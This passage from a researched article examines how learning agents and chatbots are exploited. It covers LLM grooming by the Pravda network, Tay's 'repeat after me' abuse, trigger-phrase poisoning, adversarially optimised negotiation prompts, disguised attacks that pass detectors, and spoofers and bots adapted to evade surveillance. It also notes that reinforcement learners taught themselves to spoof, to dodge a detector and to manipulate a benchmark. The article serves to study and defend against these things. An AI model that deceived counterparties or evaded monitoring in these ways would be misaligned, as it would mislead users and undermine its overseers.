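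Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and believes any account is twice as likely to post it if it is true than if it is false. If five accounts post it and the reader treats them as independent, the odds rise to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. But if one operator runs all five and would have posted the claim whether or not it was true, the posts are no evidence. A reader who averaged instead, giving each account 2% weight and their own belief the other 90%, would have moved only from 50% to 55% after one round.

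### Did Russian accounts change minds in 2016?

These models show how a bot could mislead people who give it some weight, but not how much weight real people give to bots. The best-known attempt to measure the effect concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran false Twitter accounts during the 2016 US presidential election. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses surveys of about 1,500 American Twitter users, taken in April and October 2016 and again after the election. The users also let the researchers see which accounts they followed.

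1% of the users accounted for 70% of the potential exposure to the Russian accounts, and the most exposed users were mainly strongly partisan Republicans. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

The result is good evidence against a large direct effect, but it does not rule out other effects. The researchers knew which posts could have appeared in a person's feed, but not which ones the person read. People were not exposed at random, and strong partisans had little room to move further in the direction the posts pushed. A survey of this size could also miss a shift of a fraction of a percentage point, which can matter in a close election.

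Comparing exposed and unexposed people also misses influence that spreads between them. In the earlier example, A reads the bot and B doesn't, yet their final opinions differ by only 0.03. A researcher who compared them might conclude that the bot had almost no effect, even though both would have ended up at 0 without it. A large indirect effect seems unlikely because so few people saw the Russian posts, but the study was not designed to measure one.

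### Experiments with language models

Experiments can measure cause and effect more directly, because researchers randomly assign the messages people receive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

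In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters discuss candidates with AI models. A model that argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

These effects are much larger than anything Eady and colleagues detected, but the participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, gave it several minutes of attention and heard no rival model arguing the other side. Social network users usually only glance at a bot's posts. The experiments therefore show what a language model can do once it has somebody's attention, which a bot operator must first get.

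Testing bots on real communities would close part of this gap, but it means manipulating people without their consent. University of Zurich researchers did this on a Reddit debating forum, where they posted comments written by language models under invented identities. Their draft paper reported that these comments changed users' stated views several times as often as human comments did. The forum's members come to have their views challenged, so they may be easier to persuade than most readers. After users protested in 2025, the researchers decided not to publish the paper. *Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Manipulation* (2019) avoids the ethical problem by simulating false accounts on a map of a real network, but its results depend on assumptions about how people respond.

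### Tay

People have also manipulated programs that learn from public text. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it many racist and sexist messages, and it soon began posting similar ones, including praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

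Tay is an imperfect example of a learner corrupted by what people taught it, though it is often cited as one. Users could make it repeat any sentence by telling it to "repeat after me", which required no learning, and some of its worst posts came from this feature. It is unclear how far the attack changed what Tay would have written unprompted.

Most current chatbots take in public text when developers train them and don't retrain themselves after each conversation. Many also search the web when a user asks a question. Someone who wants to influence their answers can therefore publish pages for the chatbots to find.

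### The Pravda network

The Pravda network appears to be doing this on a large scale. Its roughly 150 websites republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard concluded that the articles were meant for chatbots rather than people. This tactic is known as LLM grooming. It could exploit the same weakness as in DeGroot's model, since a chatbot that finds a story on ten Pravda sites may treat them as ten independent sources.

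NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked four chatbots 13 questions about such claims in April 2025. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified.

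Much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as if from a user trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions to get around the chatbot's safeguards. A chatbot that repeated the claim in 10% of neutral cases, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malicious ones would score 33% overall. For example, NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it and requested a yes or no.

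The two teams also counted misinformation differently. NewsGuard included answers that repeated the claim with only a note of caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. Alyukov's team also tested fewer chatbots, so some of the difference in results may come from the choice of models.

The topics mattered as well. Alyukov and colleagues put each question to the chatbots 32 times in total, which gives these rates:

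| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |

They conclude that the cause is data voids (topics on which reliable sources have published little) rather than successful grooming. If the network had influenced the chatbots broadly, its sites should also have turned up in answers to the general questions. They add that the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered it, rather than focusing on topics where they would face no competition.

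An exploiter can create a data void by inventing an event that no reliable source has any reason to cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) based its questions on such claims, including a false claim that Russia had captured a Ukrainian village. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers. Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% of those answers, and Mistral in 20%. The questions deliberately targeted the models' weak spot, so the 70% figure does not estimate how often ordinary users encounter false claims. It does show that a manipulator who gets people to ask about an invented event has a good chance of supplying the answer.

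Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the false claim either way (10 and 13 of the 34), perhaps because other sites had repeated it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes, which a chatbot might treat as more reliable than the Pravda sites themselves.

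### Ordinary questions and training data

The largest of these audits, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four AI assistants during the election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

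This finding doesn't fit either side of the earlier dispute well. The sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't be the main explanation. A coordinated campaign might have increased the citations before the election, but they didn't rise. The researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources in Russian. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely told readers that a source was linked to a state.

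The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give people in the European Union at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The estimate depends on rough assumptions, including that Ukraine is as popular a topic with chatbot users as in Google searches.

These audits mainly concern what chatbots find when they search. False text in the training data could be harder to remove, but there is less evidence that planting it works for propaganda. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. But the experiment only trained models with up to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish in response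 to a rare trigger phrase. Changing a model's answers about a well-known war is probably much harder, because the training data also contains many accurate documents about it.

There is stronger evidence that people are trying to influence chatbots. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarizes Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans by the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US and EU sanctions. The plans included imitations of Wikipedia, fake think tanks, and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. But quotas for publishing pages are easy to meet, and meeting them is little evidence that the chatbots' answers changed.

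### Swarms of AI accounts

Bots that use language models no longer have to post identical text. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that such bots could also form swarms, in which each account has its own personality but all coordinate towards a shared aim. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* identifies the main danger as synthetic consensus, the illusion that many people independently agree.

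In terms of the earlier calculation, a swarm makes five accounts run by one operator look like five witnesses. It would also be most effective against readers who look for independent confirmation, because it appears to supply it. Proposed defences include searching for agreement that is unlikely to have arisen by chance, though this too could catch real campaigners.

In the article, 22 researchers forecast swarms but do not report one in operation. The cases documented since are more modest. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), OpenAI has blocked accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, that used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns. Centrum.cz reports that the EU's diplomatic service found some use of AI in 27% of the foreign manipulation cases it recorded in 2025, after an increase of 259% in a year. These figures cover any use of AI, including translation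 and image generation. They show that manipulators have adopted the tools a swarm would need, but not that the accounts coordinate themselves or persuade more people than older bots did.

### Networks without human members

Language models mostly read one another's writing on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents post, comment and vote in forums organized by topic. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents.

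In DeGroot's model, a population whose members read each other's posts should drift towards agreement, and a few stubborn bots could determine where its opinions end up. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found little sign of this. The agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with, and no agent kept a lasting influence over the rest. An agent that barely responds to others is hard to steer through their opinions, although it may still follow an instruction it reads in a post.

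*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents on Moltbook received nearly half of all incoming interactions. If future agents learn more from what they read, this small group could become a valuable target for manipulators, because naive learning fails when a few members of a network have too much influence.

It is also uncertain how much of Moltbook's activity came from agents acting on their own. People set up the agents and could tell them what to post, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes the site as having no human users in the loop. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report in which the security firm Wiz called Moltbook a network "any human can control". Wiz had found an exposed database of the keys programs used to post as agents, so anyone else who found it could have posted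 under an agent's name.

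## Why exploitation is hard to foresee and to detect

A good record is weak evidence that an agent is safe if few of its past opponents had worked out how it behaves. Several of the agents described so far performed very well until somebody studied them. KataGo was stronger than any human Go player, and JaredFromSubway dominated sandwich trading on Ethereum until it fell into a trap.

### What ordinary tests leave out

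Trading firms usually test a new program on past data. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) calls this market replay and points out that the simulated market barely responds to the program. A learning program may therefore come to rely on price patterns that would disappear if other traders could react. The data also contains no attempts to exploit the new program, such as raising prices to mislead a trend follower, because the program didn't exist when the data was recorded.

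The alternative is a simulated market in which other trading programs respond to every order. Balch and colleagues note that it is unclear how realistic such markets are. The tester also has to supply the other programs, so a strategy the tester hasn't thought of will appear only if one of those programs can learn it.

Testing an agent against copies of itself can also miss weaknesses that other opponents could exploit. In the matching pennies experiment with language models, a naive learner broke even against a copy of itself but lost almost every round to an opponent that had learned to steer it. Manheim warns that self-play can reinforce a program's errors, as it may have done with the Go programs' blind spot.

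An agent's success also attracts exploiters. Suppose a weakness costs $50,000 to find and lets an exploiter take one cent from every $100 the agent trades. If the agent trades $1 million a year, the weakness is worth $100 a year and nobody will look for it. If the agent does so well that its owner lets it trade $10 billion a year, the weakness is worth $1 million a year. The results that justified the expansion came from a time when nobody had a reason to study the agent. If other firms copy the program, an exploiter who finds the weakness may be able to use it against all of them.

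Goldstein argues that analysing each trading algorithm in isolation is "not sufficient", because its environment consists largely of other algorithms that are also learning. For example, the AI speculators that built bubbles together could not have done so if each had been tested alone. These interactions are hard to study without simulations, because economists have no established theory of equilibrium for large reinforcement-learning programs and market data don't show who runs which algorithm. A firm testing its own program can't see its rivals' programs either.

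Tests of language-model agents have similar gaps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can each pass their own tests and still fail together, often only after many rounds of interaction, so single-question tests won't reveal the problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of security research, found that current evaluations mostly cover fixed, closed systems and often show a failure without checking whether it would have happened without the other agents.

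### Finding weaknesses before an exploiter does

Testers can also play the exploiter. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had six language models divide 100 points with an opponent, GPT-5.2. Each side had a cost of 30, so a deal produced a combined gain of 40, and either side could refuse and end with 0. A search program repeatedly rewrote the opponent's instructions and kept the versions that earned the most, with no guidance on tactics. The table shows average gains for four of the six models.

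| Model under test | Opponent's gain before the search | Opponent's gain after the search | Model's gain after the search | Model's gain with protective rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the models got close to an even split and looked sound. Afterwards, all six lost points on average, although they could have avoided any loss by refusing. GPT-5.2 apparently refused about a third of the time. Its result and its opponent's add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that they made a deal in about 13 of 20 games and that GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points per deal. The opponent mostly used invented rules, deadlines and technical constraints. In one game, it claimed that a player's score was the total minus that player's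 share, which would make a smaller share better.

The researchers then showed each model its worst games, had it turn its mistakes into a short list of rules, and added the rules to its instructions. All six models then made a gain against the same opponent. In preliminary tests, most also did well against newly optimized opponents, though a minority needed further rounds of attack and repair. This is more encouraging than the results in Go, where newly trained adversaries often beat the defended programs. The rules prevented most of the losses but did not make the models good bargainers, since they still earned less than half of the 20 points an even split would have given them.

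Preparing an agent for an exploiter doesn't have to make it worse at its ordinary work. Spooner and Savani (2020) trained simulated market makers against an adversary in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. These market makers outperformed conventionally trained ones when tested with or without the adversary.

People can look for weaknesses too. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers ran agents in a live laboratory for two weeks and invited colleagues to try to break them. This exposed failures in natural interactions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends continuing such attacks after deployment, inside the market where the agents trade, and testing groups of agents as well as individual ones.

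Adversarial testing can therefore find many weaknesses first, especially when the rules are clear and the outcome is easy to score, as in bargaining. But an agent that withstands the tests may still have weaknesses that a different search or a larger budget would have found. In a stock market, the tester also has to guess what the other traders will do.

### When losses look like bad luck

An exploited agent's own performance measures may look normal or even improve. The buyer in the repeated auction overpaid for thousands of rounds and still had no regret. If bots push a post up a ranking, the extra exposure brings in real reactions, and the ranking algorithm may then score the promotion as a success.

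Profit is harder to distort, but chance can hide a small loss. Suppose an exploiter lowers the average profit per trade by δ, and σ is the standard deviation of profit, a measure of how much it normally varies from trade to trade. The number of trades needed to detect the loss is about

trades needed = 6.2 × (σ / δ)²

This assumes that trades are independent and that the victim knows its normal average profit, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real loss. The table uses a standard deviation of $50.

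| Average loss per trade | Trades needed | Total lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 620 | $3,100 |
| $1 | 15,500 | $15,500 |
| $0.50 | 62,000 | $31,000 |
| $0.10 | 1.5 million | $155,000 |

The program in the earlier spoofing example lost $5 each time it was deceived. The victim would need about 620 trades to notice a spoofer who targeted every trade, but about 62,000 to notice one who targeted one trade in ten, because the average loss would be only 50 cents per trade. Halving the average loss quadruples the number of trades needed, so a patient exploiter can take twice as much before the victim notices.

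Real traders need even more data, because they don't know their normal average profit exactly. A victim that estimates it from past trades needs twice as many trades after the exploitation begins, plus an equal number from before. Even a clear drop in profit could be due to new competitors or a quieter market rather than exploitation. A trader that suspects spoofing could ignore the order book on randomly chosen trades and compare the results with those of its other trades. This would help separate the effect of false orders from general changes in the market, but it would also take many trades.

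An exploiter can also design its deception to pass the checks a victim is likely to make. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies attackers that alter what an agent observes while keeping the overall pattern of observations close to normal. If the altered observations follow exactly the same pattern as normal ones, no statistical test can tell them apart better than guessing.

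This disguise reduces the harm an attacker can do. In the paper's simplest example, the agent observes one situation a third of the time and another two thirds of the time. An attacker that always shows it the wrong situation reverses these proportions, which the agent can notice. An attacker that preserves the proportions must sometimes show the true situation, so the agent keeps a sixth of its normal reward instead of losing all of it.

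Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested conventional and disguised attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. A detector set to raise false alarms 3% of the time caught almost all the conventional attacks but few of the disguised ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also had trouble telling disguised attacks from normal behaviour.

The attackers in these experiments could change the victim's observations directly and knew how the simulated system worked, advantages that a market exploiter may lack. The victims also had no record of their rewards to check during an attack, whereas a trader can see its profits. The experiments show that passing a good statistical test doesn't rule out an attack, but they don't measure how easily someone could hide one in a real market.

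### Proving manipulation

Manipulation isn't obvious even to an exchange or regulator that can see orders from many traders, because cancelling orders is routine. In an hour of real orders that Balch and colleagues examined, traders placed about 41,500 new limit orders and made 38,791 full or partial cancellations. These figures don't give the share of orders cancelled, since a trader can cancel parts of one order several times. An honest market maker cancels orders whenever the price moves, because its old offers would otherwise lose money.

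A US spoofing case depends on proof of intent. Sarao's program helped provide that proof because it constantly moved its sell orders to keep them from being filled. A reinforcement learner may contain no instruction to spoof. Byrd's Q-learner, for example, learned to spoof because it was rewarded for profit. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes another experiment, in which a program trained to maximize profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. A prosecutor might work out what such a program did but find no evidence that anyone intended it.

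EU rules depend less on intent. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers orders, trades and "any other behaviour" that gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove that the trader meant to mislead. Criminal cases generally still require intent. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch financial regulator AFM, also describes RTS 6, a separate set of EU rules for algorithmic trading. These rules require firms to test and monitor their programs, keep records, and prevent the programs from behaving in unintended ways. In the regulator's view, a firm remains fully accountable for a program that learns for itself.

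The EU approach is easier to apply to learning programs, but regulators still have to decide which signals are misleading. A market maker that places a large order and cancels it seconds later because of bad news has briefly signaled demand that no longer exists. The same sequence could be a spoof. Records of what the program observed and how it had behaved in similar situations would help regulators tell the two apart.

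Goldstein sees the same difficulty with collusion. Regulators look for communication or intent because they doubt that people can sustain collusion without it, but his simulated programs colluded just by learning from results. He argues that regulators may have to change their approach for markets where algorithms trade. Tsaknaki and colleagues emphasize prevention more, through careful design of the rewards that programs learn from.

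Some exploitation may also be legal. AFM describes how a learning program could recognize a large investor's order from a pattern of steady buying, buy ahead of the rest of the order, and make the investor pay more. The program would use only patterns in public trading, whereas traditional front-running relies on inside information about a customer's order. An overseer might detect the behaviour but have no clear rule against it.

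### Detectors and manipulators that adapt

A manipulator that knows how a detector works can change its behaviour to avoid being caught. Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, simulated this with a spoofer that buys shares, places large false buy orders to raise the price, and then sells. They trained a detector to tell the spoofer's orders from an honest market maker's. A second program then altered the false orders to look more like the market maker's while changing them as little as possible. Wang and Wellman retrained the detector on the altered orders and repeated the process twice more.

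| Version of the spoofer | Effect on prices, relative to the original | Average profit | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 411 | | 100% |
| First adaptation | 0.50 | 362 | 0.6% | 100% |
| Second adaptation | 0.30 | 310 | 0% | 100% |
| Third adaptation | 0.22 | 303 | 0% | 100% |

Each new version evaded the existing detector almost completely, and retraining the detector caught it every time. But each adaptation further weakened the spoofer's effect on prices. The same trading without false orders earned 324, so spoofing added no profit from the second adaptation onwards. The adapted orders were also more likely to be executed by accident. Surveillance can thus reduce manipulation even if it never catches the latest version, because spoof orders become less effective as they are made to look more like an honest market maker's.

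The researchers knew which orders came from the spoofer, so they could immediately label new examples for retraining the detectors. A real regulator has to discover a new tactic before it can train a detector to recognize it. Wang and Wellman used simulated data because few real order records are known to involve manipulation. They also compared the spoofer with only one kind of honest trader, and acknowledge that a cleverer manipulator might evade detection without losing so much of its effect.

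Byrd's Q-learner learned to avoid a detector, but most of the traders that read the order book still lost heavily. A regulator that judged success by the number of alerts might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

*Hide-and-Shill* (2025) applies a similar method to people who promote cryptocurrencies on social media. Its detector, trained against simulated promoters that change their tactics, identified manipulation better than several older methods.

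### How many flagged accounts are bots?

Platforms that look for bots have to check many honest accounts. Suppose 1% of accounts are bots, and a detector flags 95% of bots and 5% of honest accounts. Out of 10,000 accounts, it flags 95 of the 100 bots and 495 of the 9,900 honest accounts. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged accounts are bots.

The result depends heavily on how common bots are. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) cites an estimate that 9% to 15% of Twitter users were bots in 2017. The table shows the same detector applied to 10,000 accounts in each case.

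| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 9% | 855 | 455 | 65% |
| 15% | 1,425 | 425 | 77% |

If only 1% of accounts are bots, the detector would have to flag no more than about one real person in 1,000 for 90% of its flags to be correct. A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and completely independent of it, about 78% of the accounts flagged by both would be bots. But two detectors that look for frequent posting will tend to flag the same enthusiastic people.

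Real detectors are often less accurate than the one in this example, especially when bot operators try to evade them. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein, 2026) describes attacks that reduced the accuracy of language-model detectors by up to 48%. A combination of several models was still 86% accurate under strong attacks. If it were equally accurate on bots and people, and 1% of accounts were bots, only about 6% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

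People also have trouble detecting bots. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a private social network with 80 bots trained by reinforcement learning to spread opinions while avoiding an automated detector. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part and reported accounts they suspected. Their F1 score, which combines the share of bots found with the share of reports that were correct, was about 0.45 out of a possible 1. Someone who found 45% of the bots and was right in 45% of their reports would get this score.

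The experiment was easier than the real task in one respect, because bots made up 26% of all accounts. Combining people's reports with automated predictions worked better than using either alone. The paper also reports large differences between groups of participants, but some are hard to interpret. For example, the 72 participants with a master's degree or higher scored only 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with scores of about 0.45 for both men and women.

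Published accuracy figures may also overstate how well bot detectors work in everyday use. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that many benchmarks compare bots with randomly chosen people, who are easy to tell apart from bots because most post much less. Very active honest users would be a harder and more useful comparison. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, earlier detectors also supplied some of the labels for a widely used set of a million Twitter accounts, so a new detector may score well by repeating their mistakes.

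Detectors also become outdated. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) recounts a 2017 finding that an earlier generation of detectors performed much worse on bots designed to look human. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) reports that newer detectors still often perform worse on unfamiliar data or new kinds of bots. A platform can retrain its detector on accounts the detector has flagged, but this risks teaching it to repeat its false alarms. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that this could silence legitimate minority voices.

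An unreliable flag can still be useful if the consequence is mild. A platform might ask flagged users to confirm a phone number or temporarily give their reactions less weight. If only 16% of flags are correct, suspending every flagged account would remove about five people for each bot.

### What supervisors have proposed

AFM makes some of the most specific proposals for markets with learning programs:

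- Firms should record each version of a model, its retraining, any change to its objective, and every human intervention.
- Firms should be able to show that safeguards still work after retraining, and regulators should monitor how models behave in live trading.
- Tests should check whether many similar models would react to the same signal in the same way.
- Every agent that can place, change or cancel orders should have a named person or company responsible for it. Any agent that it creates should have the same regulatory status.
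- Surveillance should cover the information that models read, as well as the orders they place.

The last proposal addresses cases such as a false post on X in April 2025 about a pause in US tariffs. The account had just over 1,100 followers, yet AFM reports that the S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7% to a gain of 3.4% within minutes, before the White House denied the rumour. The regulator attributes the speed of the reaction partly to trading programs that read such posts, though the price movement alone doesn't show how much they contributed.

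These measures would help with some problems more than others. A named owner would make it clear whom to hold responsible, and a retraining record could show that harmful behaviour began after a particular change. But if the recorded objective was simply to make a profit, the record would not show whether anyone intended the program to mislead other traders. The record also would not help a victim notice a loss of 50 cents per trade. A program that learns to avoid live monitoring might also keep causing harm without triggering alerts.

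The AFM calls its study exploratory and its main recommendations "priorities for debate". It also notes that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread. Its proposal to test how models interact faces the difficulty Goldstein identified, because no firm can include its rivals' confidential programs in a test. The regulator calls on national and international authorities to cooperate, but it does not specify who would collect the models or run them together.
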